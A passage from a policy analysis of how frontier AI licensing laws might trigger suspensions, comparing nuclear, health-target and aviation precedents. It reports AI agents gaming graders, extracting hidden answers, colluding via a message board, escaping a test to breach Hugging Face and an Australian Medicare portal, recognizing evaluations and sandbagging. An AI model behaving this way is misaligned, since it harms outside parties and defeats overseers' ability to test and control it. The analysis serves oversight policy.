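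Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, without a judge's approval. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would keep running until a judge agreed to halt it, though federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked. But the judge could only grant or refuse what the department asked for, and the department could choose never to ask. If the department had to go to court within a few days of an evaluator's report, it would lose that choice, and the draft would become a type of review trigger.

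Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it would be subject to the law, and because in June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of its models out of public use without first persuading a judge. The argument for involving a judge doesn't depend on who makes it, but Congress should expect a developer drafting a law to take more care to prevent needless suspensions than suspensions that come too late.

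### Nuclear reactors: automatic shutdown, restart by permission

American nuclear regulation has long combined an automatic duty to shut down with discretion over the restart. Every power reactor has safety limits on quantities such as coolant pressure, set to protect the barriers around the radioactive material. In many Westinghouse reactors, for example, coolant pressure must not exceed 2,735 pounds per square inch, about 110 percent of the system's design pressure.

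Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.36, an operator whose reactor exceeds a safety limit must shut it down. The operator must also notify the commission, investigate the cause and record what it has done to prevent a recurrence. It may not resume operation until the commission authorizes it. The rule leaves no discretion over the shutdown, but someone still has to judge whether the operator has understood and fixed the problem.

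The same rule contains milder triggers that operate earlier. Operators must set automatic devices to correct an abnormal condition before it reaches a safety limit, often by shutting down the reactor. The operator can usually restart after an ordinary shutdown of this kind without special permission, and officials have to authorize a restart only after the rarest and most serious events. The rule also requires certain equipment to be in working order. If a backup diesel generator fails, a typical license gives the operator about three days to repair it before the reactor must begin shutting down. The commission can waive such a deadline when a sudden shutdown would be riskier than a short delay.

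A license for a frontier developer could copy this arrangement. The developer's monitoring system would cut off any model that tried to reach an outside network, and the developer could restart it after reviewing what had happened. If a model reached one, the developer would need the regulator's permission to restart it. The regulator would not have to examine hundreds of failed attempts.

Engineers can calculate a pressure limit from the strength of the equipment, and instruments can measure the pressure continuously. Frontier AI has no equally reliable gauge, though a cheap screening test followed by a fuller examination might reduce false alarms.

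### The Reactor Oversight Process

Most problems at nuclear plants never come near a safety limit. Since 2000 the commission has handled them through the Reactor Oversight Process, which replaced a system that operators and outside reviewers had criticized as subjective. Operators report performance indicators every quarter, and inspectors grade the faults they find. Indicators and faults are both rated on a four-color scale, from green through white and yellow to red.

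One indicator counts unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. It is rated white above three, yellow above six and red above 25. For many inspection findings, the staff estimate how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. A finding is rated white from an increase of one in a million, yellow from one in 100,000 and red from one in 10,000.

The commission then uses a five-column table to convert the colors into a response. A plant with only green results gets the standard inspections. One or two white results bring an extra inspection, and a yellow result brings a larger one. A red result can lead to a broad examination of the plant and its management. Senior officials can depart from the table, but they must formally approve each exception.

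The commission would normally order a plant to stop operating only if the plant were in the final column, for unacceptable performance. No color puts a plant there automatically. Officials have to judge the plant's performance as a whole, and they appear never to have placed an operating plant in that column. The process forces the commission to investigate, but it leaves the decision to suspend a license almost as discretionary as before.

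The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the process fairly favorably in 2006. Inspectors had recorded more than 4,000 findings since 2001, and 79 of the 103 operating reactors had received additional oversight for some period, so the triggers had clearly changed what inspectors did. But about 97 percent of the findings were of low significance, so the process depended heavily on inspectors recognizing the few that mattered. In 2013 the GAO also found that some of the commission's regional offices recorded many more low-level findings per reactor than others, which suggests that inspectors applied the same scale differently.

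The most serious failure was at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio that had green results. In 2001 the commission's staff worried about cracks in that type of reactor and drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year, but then agreed to let it run until February 16, 2002. In March, workers found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant.

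The commission's inspector general concluded that officials had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The indicators had not detected the corrosion, and pressure and temperature had never exceeded a safety limit, so the decision was left to officials' discretion. They had hesitated to close the plant while it was running, but found it much easier to keep it shut after the corrosion was discovered, when it could not restart without the commission's approval. It stayed shut for about two years.

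These arrangements may be changing, because President Trump ordered the commission in May 2025 to overhaul its regulations.

### When a duty to decide becomes a routine refusal

Wildlife law shows how a review trigger can fail even when it has a deadline. In 1982 Congress gave the federal government twelve months to answer a petition to protect an endangered species. Officials could grant protection, refuse it, or reply that the species deserved protection but other work took priority. They gave the last answer so often that by 2011 the backlog had reached 251 species, some of which had waited for decades. Officials had to reconsider each species every year, but they could repeat the same answer. They agreed to clear the backlog only after environmental groups sued.

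A law on AI licenses should therefore set a deadline for a decision, not count postponement as a decision, and let someone enforce the deadline. The Supreme Court held in *Norton v. SUWA* (2004) that courts can order an agency to take a required action but generally can't dictate what it decides. A developer has no reason to sue a regulator for failing to consider a suspension, and the public may never learn of a confidential referral. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress could give the right to sue over a missed deadline to the state attorneys general who receive referrals, provided it also set the Secretary a deadline.

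If a trigger operates 200 times a year and the regulator has one team to handle the cases, the team has little more than a day for each and will probably start copying its reasons from one decision to the next. A trigger that operates five times a year gives the same team about ten weeks per case, but it will miss more dangers.

A duty to decide doesn't solve the commitment problem, because even a careful regulator may decide not to act. If a suspension would do more harm to users than it prevents, a regulator that cares only about the public will still waive it. A review trigger makes the regulator do so openly, which may embarrass it, but the suspension would still do more harm than good. To deter the developer, the law would need a minimum response, or a presumption in favor of suspension that the developer couldn't rebut by pointing to the harm to its users.

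Repeated decisions can also become a formality when continuing a restriction is the easy choice. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since Jimmy Carter declared it in 1979. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must make a new finding from current facts, not just issue a renewal notice. But the same official would still be judging their own earlier decision, and keeping the model switched off would protect them from blame for any disaster it might otherwise cause.

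### When a presumption hardens into a rule

In 1963 the Supreme Court held that a merger giving a company an excessive share of a concentrated market was presumed unlawful unless the company could show that it wouldn't harm competition. Over the next few years, companies almost never managed to show this. In 1966 the Court ruled against a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains with only 7.5 percent of local sales combined. Justice Potter Stewart complained in dissent that the only consistency he could find in such cases was that "the Government always wins". From 1974 the Court gave companies more room to rebut the government's figures, so the presumption weakened even though Congress hadn't changed the law.

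A presumption against an AI developer could harden even faster, because the developer would have to prove that a model *won't* do something dangerous, which no number of successful tests can fully establish. Presumptive suspensions would in practice be automatic if officials demanded near certainty, and would hardly ever take effect if officials accepted any plausible report from the developer's own experts. A legislature could limit the drift toward either extreme by listing what counts as a rebuttal, such as a successful retest by a laboratory that the developer didn't choose. But if nothing outside the list counts, the regulator only has to check whether the developer has done what is on it, and the presumption has become a rule with exceptions.

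## Can danger be measured well enough to suspend a license on a number?

Automatic and presumptive triggers both need a condition that someone can check, and numerical conditions are usually the easiest. Legislators could use the amount of computation used to build a model, its score on a test, or a count of incidents. All three have problems even if every developer reports honestly.

### Training computation

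A developer can work out how much computation it used to train a model from the number of its chips and how long they ran, but this figure is a weak sign of danger. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, attributes this to a change in training methods. Developers pre-train a model on huge quantities of text, then refine it in post-training. Until about 2024, most used a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Then researchers found better ways to train models to reason through a problem before answering, and these models needed only about a tenth of the pre-training to perform as well. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model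 that cost $22 million to train could match one that cost $202 million.

The $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. Congress, falls between the two figures, so the bill might cover the older model but not the equally capable newer one. The result depends on which computation counts as development. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, but thinks OpenAI probably used more computation on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A dollar threshold also loosens as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves, a developer can use twice as many operations before the law applies.

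A threshold in operations avoids the price problem but still needs a definition of training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several questions the definition must settle, such as whether to count work repeated after a failed training run. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, settles one by counting post-training, but it doesn't mention the computation used to generate artificial training data. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25 operations to generate data and 9 × 10^25 to train a model on it. The total exceeds the bill's threshold of 10^26 only if generating the data counts.

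Many models also do better on the same task when they can use more computation after training to work on it, and measures of training computation can't capture this. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which could outperform many frontier models at coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in California's vetoed bill, SB 1047.

A fixed compute threshold can also become too broad. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to cross it, and the regulator has to supervise models that are no longer unusual. A fixed ability threshold has the same weakness. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI expected any ability that appears at the frontier to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. By then, suspending the license of the first developer to reach the threshold would do little to stop others from using the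 ability.

Computation may still be the best available way to decide which models to examine. Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception and GPT-6 to need more computation than GPT-4.5. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather identify developers by their annual spending on AI research, a measure that is harder to avoid by training a smaller model. But either measure only identifies who needs supervision. A company doesn't become dangerous just by crossing a spending threshold, and suspending its license for that alone would amount to a cap on size.

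Misconduct can be easier to establish than danger. If a license allows training runs of up to 10^26 operations and the developer knowingly runs a larger one, the operation count proves the violation, and a legislature could reasonably make suspension automatic.

### One model, two scores

A test score is closer to what legislators care about, but it depends on how testers run the test. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

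The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

The amount of reasoning testers allowed also affected the score, but mainly in the Standard harness. Astra scored 17.5 percent there at low effort, 35.2 percent with reasoning switched off, and 62.7 percent at maximum effort, so more reasoning doesn't always give a higher score. In the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every setting. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with the maximum.

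ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but scores on a test of simulated break-ins could vary in the same way. If the law required suspension at a score of 80 percent, the choice of harness would decide whether a company kept its license. ARC Prize defends both harnesses because the Standard harness compares companies' models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its own company's tools. The Provider Adapter score seems more important for a safety law, because an attacker would use the best tools available.

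But the best tools keep improving, so a model's score can rise without any change to the model. On July 29, a month after the first limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the model did far better when it could retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. A licensed model could cross a trigger in the same way months after passing its official test, so the law would have to require retests and say which tools the testers should use.

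Careless comparisons are another risk. Many reports set Astra's 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made this mistake. A regulator could make it too if a statute referred only to a "score".

### One model, three time horizons

GPT-5.6 Sol also produced a harder measurement problem. METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon" from software tasks. A horizon of ten hours means the model succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person about ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

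METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored such attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
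| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Under a law that suspended a license at 20 hours, the model would keep its license if cheating counted as failure and lose it under either of the other methods. Even the usual method would leave the result uncertain, because 20 hours lies well inside its interval.

Legislators could specify the usual method, but the right method depends on which danger they want to measure. Cheating is a failure if the test is meant to show whether a model can carry out a long research project as instructed, but if the concern is whether it can break into computer systems, finding a way around the test's defenses is some evidence that it can.

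Although METR considered none of the three numbers robust, it still judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. A regulator bound by a 20-hour trigger would lack the discretion to weigh evidence this way.

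However, that judgment wasn't fully independent. Some of the evidence came from OpenAI, which had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on its confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The judgment also covered only automated research, and within three weeks the same model had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

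### The Hugging Face attack: one incident or 700?

Incidents can be hard to count, as the attack on Hugging Face shows, even though they have actually happened and so might seem free of the uncertainties of testing.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that were stuck found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat.

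Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

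An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also reproduced an exploit and copied private data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and an account on another, unnamed service.

The incident also has no obvious start or end. OpenAI dates the first message between agents to May 12, but Wijk and colleagues describe the events before July as separate "earlier incidents". OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, which erased the message board, but agents had set up a new one by July 8. On July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

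| What the law counts | Number of incidents |
|---|---|
| The whole episode, May to July | 1 |
| Models that took part | 2 |
| Outside parties whose systems or accounts the agents entered | At least 3 |
| Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 |

A law that suspended a license after three incidents in a year would therefore apply under two of these counts but not the others.

An early draft of SB 53, which became California's law on frontier AI, referred to damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", as quoted in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Under that wording, the whole attack would probably count as one event. Grouping makes a law stricter if its trigger is an amount of damage, because the losses are added together. Five related break-ins that cost $30 million each would pass a $100 million threshold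 only if they counted as one event. If the trigger is a number of incidents, grouping makes the law more lenient, because the five break-ins count as one.

### Does an attack that began inside a test count?

The AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The draft is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so the drafters presumably didn't have this attack in mind.

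Tom's Hardware concluded that the emergency power would not appear to cover an identical event, while Broadband Breakfast treated the question as open in November. The power arguably would cover it, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. On that reading, the exclusion stopped applying once the agents got out. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define and which need not take place in a controlled environment.

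Even if the government won that argument, it would face another over which model the law covers. The bill applies to technology that a company offers to others, but the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI had kept for internal use. GPT-5.6 Sol was available to customers but played a smaller part.

The FRONTIER Act fits the attack better. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" has four parts, which give different answers:

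- **Access to model weights:** OpenAI's account describes stolen passwords and access to servers, but doesn't report that agents reached any weights.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk:** nothing suggests that the attack caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- **Loss of control:** this probably applies. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but the agents left their isolated environment and attacked another company without human direction. This part has no exception for tests.
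- **Deception of the developer:** this is unclear. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, but the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and someone would have to decide whether a scorer counts as monitoring.

Under this bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack if the models were above the compute threshold. If a licensing law used the same definition to trigger suspension, the result would depend mainly on how officials interpreted "loss of control".

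A drafter could reduce these disputes by counting an incident whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, even during a test. If the law counted each outside party once, the July events would count as at least three incidents. The rule would still count a harmless intrusion the same as a destructive one, so it suits a mild consequence, such as an investigation, better than revocation.

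According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 mean that some kinds of event count as critical safety incidents only if they result in harm. This makes an incident easier to prove, but it leaves out near-disasters, which may be the most useful warnings a regulator gets.

Counts also depend on how well a company watches its models. Suppose one developer has ten escapes in a year and detects 80 percent of them, while another has twenty and detects 30 percent. If both report every escape they detect, the first reports eight and the second reports six. A trigger set at seven would suspend only the first developer's license, even though it had half as many escapes.

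Recognizing an incident also takes judgment. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using a message board. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios, and someone counting incidents that week might honestly have reported none.

### How many suspensions would be mistaken?

Suppose developers submit 20 new models a year, and only one is dangerous. A test is right 90 percent of the time, for dangerous and harmless models alike, and a developer's license is suspended if its model fails. On average, 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 harmless ones (10 percent of 19) fail each year. About two in three suspensions are therefore mistaken, even though the test is usually right.

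This happens because harmless models are much more common than dangerous ones. If ten of the 20 models were dangerous, the same test would produce nine correct suspensions and one mistaken one. If only one model in 200 were dangerous, about 96 percent of suspensions would be mistaken. Nobody knows which of these proportions of dangerous models is closest to the real one for frontier AI.

If the law requires a second test after each alarm and suspends a license only when the model fails both, mistaken suspensions fall from 1.9 a year to 0.19, provided the two tests' errors are independent. But the chance of missing the dangerous model rises from 10 percent to 19 percent, because passing either test is enough to avoid suspension.

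The second test prevents 1.71 mistaken suspensions a year but lets through an extra 0.09 dangerous models, so it is worthwhile unless missing a dangerous model is more than 19 times as bad as suspending a harmless one. Missing a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe could easily be that much worse. In that case, a legislature could have the license suspended at the first alarm and restored if the second test finds no danger. Harmless models would be unavailable only during the retest, but a dangerous model that passed it would still return.

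A regulator with discretion has to use the same tests, but can also consider the model's safeguards, its users and how the testers got the result. In this example, the regulator's review works like a second test with its own error rate. Suppose officials review every alarm and judge correctly 70 percent of the time, whatever caused it.

| When the license is suspended | Chance of stopping the dangerous model | Harmless models suspended each year | Share of suspensions that are mistaken |
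|---|---|---|---|
| After one alarm | 90% | 1.9 | 68% |
| If a second test agrees | 81% | 0.19 | 19% |
| If officials agree | 63% | 0.57 | 48% |

These officials would spare most of the harmless models but would miss the dangerous one more than a third of the time. They would have to judge correctly 90 percent of the time to match the second test. Weighing more evidence therefore helps only if officials do it well. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that even specialists may have to rely on information from the developer.

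Independent tests are also hard to achieve. If two laboratories both used a harness like ARC Prize's Standard one, they might underestimate a model for the same reason, and the second test would then add very little.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence about incidents would come from outside investigations that go deeper than the one at OpenAI. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior, according to The Decoder. With that access, investigators could establish whether several intrusions had a common cause, which would help a regulator decide whether to treat them as one incident or many.

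Governments need to know the tests' real error rates. In the example, a single test that was right 99 percent of the time would suspend only 0.19 harmless models a year, as few as two weaker tests used together, and would miss 1 percent of dangerous models.

It would take far too long to confirm through ordinary use that a test is this good. Testers would need about 300 correct results in a row to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. At 20 models a year, that would take 15 years. Learning how often the test misses dangerous models would take even longer, because the example has only one such model a year. Testers would need 29 years without a miss to show, at the same confidence level, that the test misses fewer than 10 percent of them.

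A government could get an answer sooner by having researchers train models with known dangerous abilities, under tight security, and mix them with harmless ones. Several laboratories would then test the models, each using its own harness, without knowing which were dangerous. If the laboratories nearly always agreed and were right about a given ability, legislators would have good grounds for an automatic trigger based on it. If they often disagreed, a failed test would justify closer examination but not automatic suspension. The results could well differ between abilities, since testers can check directly whether a model broke into a simulated network but can't safely let it build a biological weapon.

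## Would developers game the triggers?

A developer games a trigger when it changes the measurement or the report without changing the danger. Laboratories can estimate a test's error rate when nobody gains from a wrong result, but a developer about to lose its license would gain a great deal from one.

### Why a penalty distorts its own measure

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Bevan and Hood (2006) explain in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that people change their conduct when they know officials will use the data to control them. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a similar observation in the same decade and added that using a measure for control corrupts the activity as well as the measure. A school judged by exam results may teach only what is on the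 exam, so its scores rise while its pupils learn less of everything else.

A model's score on simulated break-ins may track real danger fairly closely while developers use it only for research. If a developer would lose its license at a score of 50 percent, it has a reason to train its model to fail those particular tasks. A score of 45 percent would then be much weaker evidence of what the model can do.

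A developer could avoid a trigger in at least five ways:

- It could stop just below the level, for example by training a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations when the limit is 10^26.
- It could split or rename a model. Two specialized models of 6 × 10^25 operations each would stay under the same limit, and the developer could send each request to whichever model suited it. If the law counts incidents per model, a new name would reset the count.
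- It could test weakly. If a model has a 10 percent chance of completing a break-in on each independent attempt, it completes about 10 percent of the tasks when testers allow one attempt and about 65 percent when they allow ten.
- It could record an event as a software bug or a security flaw rather than an incident.
- It could find out late, by keeping few records or seldom reviewing them.

Keeping a model below a trigger level isn't always gaming, because if the smaller model really is less dangerous, the law has worked. Developers can also run weak tests or discover problems late without lying, which makes both hard to punish.

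### Ambulances, diesel cars and building sites

From 2001, the English health service published star ratings for its hospitals and ambulance services, and managers whose organizations did badly could lose their jobs. Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some reached only 40 percent in that time. By the end of the first year that the target counted toward their stars, the worst service reached nearly 70 percent.

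Bevan and Hood report that inspectors found "corrected" response times in a third of ambulance services. In accurate records, the number of calls falls unevenly as response times get longer. Some services' records instead had a spike at the eight-minute limit, which strongly suggests that staff had moved calls from just above the limit to just below it. The definition of a life-threatening emergency was also loose enough that some services put fewer than 10 percent of their emergency calls in that category, and others more than 50 percent.

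Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure they could meet the limit. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96 percent of patients were dealt with inside the limit, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had been. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

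In the studies that Bevan and Hood collected, between 7 and 33 percent of organizations had gamed a target. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so the true share could be higher. The targets probably still did some good. By March 2003, almost no patient in England had officially waited more than a year for a hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which didn't use star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 percent of those waiting had waited that long. Nicholas Timmins, a health policy writer quoted by LSE, has no doubt that the system worked. Bevan and Hood are more cautious because they can't tell how much of the improvement was real.

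Some cheating can be acceptable in a health service if most patients are treated sooner. It is less acceptable when a trigger is meant to prevent catastrophe, because the one developer that cheats may have the dangerous model.

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time and the air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road with portable instruments. Two Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory exceeded the limit on the road, one by a factor of 15 to 35 and the other by a factor of 5 to 20. More careful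 laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed the cheating.

Workplace injury counts resemble the incident counts that an AI law might use. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with a separate count of injuries. Contractors whose workers rated the safety climate as good had left out 47 percent of the injuries that belonged in the logs, while those with a poor rating had left out 81 percent. At those rates, a contractor with a poor safety climate and 250 injuries would log about 48, fewer than the 53 logged by a contractor with a good climate and 100 injuries.

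Lipscomb and colleagues (2013) surveyed about a thousand apprentice carpenters in the United States. Injury reporting was about half as common where employers disciplined workers over injuries, but rewards for low injury counts made little difference. A survey can't prove that discipline caused the lower reporting, but an automatic suspension is much closer to discipline than to a lost bonus.

### Models that recognize tests

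An AI model can learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote for that purpose. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Each score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest did best in each of the three commercial families. These results show that models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they act on it.

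Some models also mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception. In 41.1 percent of samples, Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo had three days to test Astra and saw little misbehavior, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence about the model either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

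It is less clear whether models act differently when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes experiments with conflicting results. In one, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, the same kind of change had at most small effects on the answers of reasoning models with published weights.

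A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions such as attacking outside software projects. It often suspected that the setting was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. A developer facing automatic suspension would make that argument, and the regulator might be unable to refute it.

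A trigger based on ability has a different weakness, because a model could fail the test on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in tests undetected when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. That doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted. Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance in Claude Opus 4.6 and found no explicit cases, but the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's warning that subtle ones could easily escape its checks. The OpenAI result matters most if the developer is dishonest, since the developer could train a model to fail the official test. The developer would leave evidence in its training records and among its staff, as Volkswagen did, but an investigator would have to know to look there.

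### The Medicare portal: 54 days and 29 days

On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending broke into an Australian government website. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health institute, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent reached patients' records.

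Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of "billions" of past test and training runs. On September 10 the company emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

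Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on September 1 without mentioning the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), though Altman may not have known about it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long".

OpenAI seems not to have known of the breach for about 54 days, and it then knew for 29 more without telling Australia. Under a law requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have been almost four weeks late, but the law wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before discovery. The 29-day delay doesn't prove that OpenAI was concealing the breach. The email described what the agent had done, although it called the matter a "security vulnerability", and a company checking many old runs may need time to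 confirm each case. A regulator would need internal messages to tell whether the company was working slowly or had decided to wait.

Like OpenAI, Google was late to acknowledge an incident. It confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May.

### The developer who looks hardest finds most

OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched old records. If it had not searched, it would have had nothing to report and no reporting deadline to meet.

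Suppose a developer's models cause ten incidents a year and the law suspends its license after five reports. If its monitoring has a 30 percent chance of catching each incident, the chance of suspension is about 15 percent. If the developer raises that detection rate to 80 percent, the chance of suspension rises to more than 99 percent, even though the models are no more dangerous and the developer knows far more about what they do.

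The usual answer is to penalize hiding an incident more heavily than having one. This helps once the developer knows about the incident. But if the heavier penalty applies only to incidents the developer knew about, it also gives the developer another reason not to look, because it can't be penalized for hiding an incident it never found. The law would also have to penalize poor monitoring, such as failing to keep complete records or to search them every month.

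American aviation protects people who report safety problems. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain for the same reason, but their company had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting program, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has received the reports and removed the names.

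A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations, or pilots found to have committed a violation in the previous five years. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year. Aviation officials use these reports as warnings of safety problems, but a trigger that counted reports would turn them into grounds for suspension.

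A frontier AI law could copy this by ensuring that a prompt report of an unintentional incident never counts toward a suspension for misconduct, but it couldn't let a dangerous model keep running. A safety suspension costs the developer as much as a punitive one, so the worst incidents would remain the most tempting to hide. Pilots may also be more motivated to report than companies are, because they are on board if the next flight crashes.

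### Making a trigger harder to game

Legislators could use several triggers at once. If a developer has a 50 percent chance of evading each of three triggers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 12.5 percent chance of evading all three. But a model that recognizes when it is being tested could evade all three together. Extra triggers also cause more false alarms. If three independent tests each fail 10 percent of harmless models, about 27 percent of harmless models would fail at least one.

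Bevan and Hood favor random visits and keeping some details of the monitoring uncertain. Drivers may know where a speed camera is without knowing whether it is switched on. An AI regulator could similarly publish the dangers it tests for but keep the tasks and dates secret. This stops a developer from training a model on the official tasks, but it doesn't stop the model from detecting that it is being tested.

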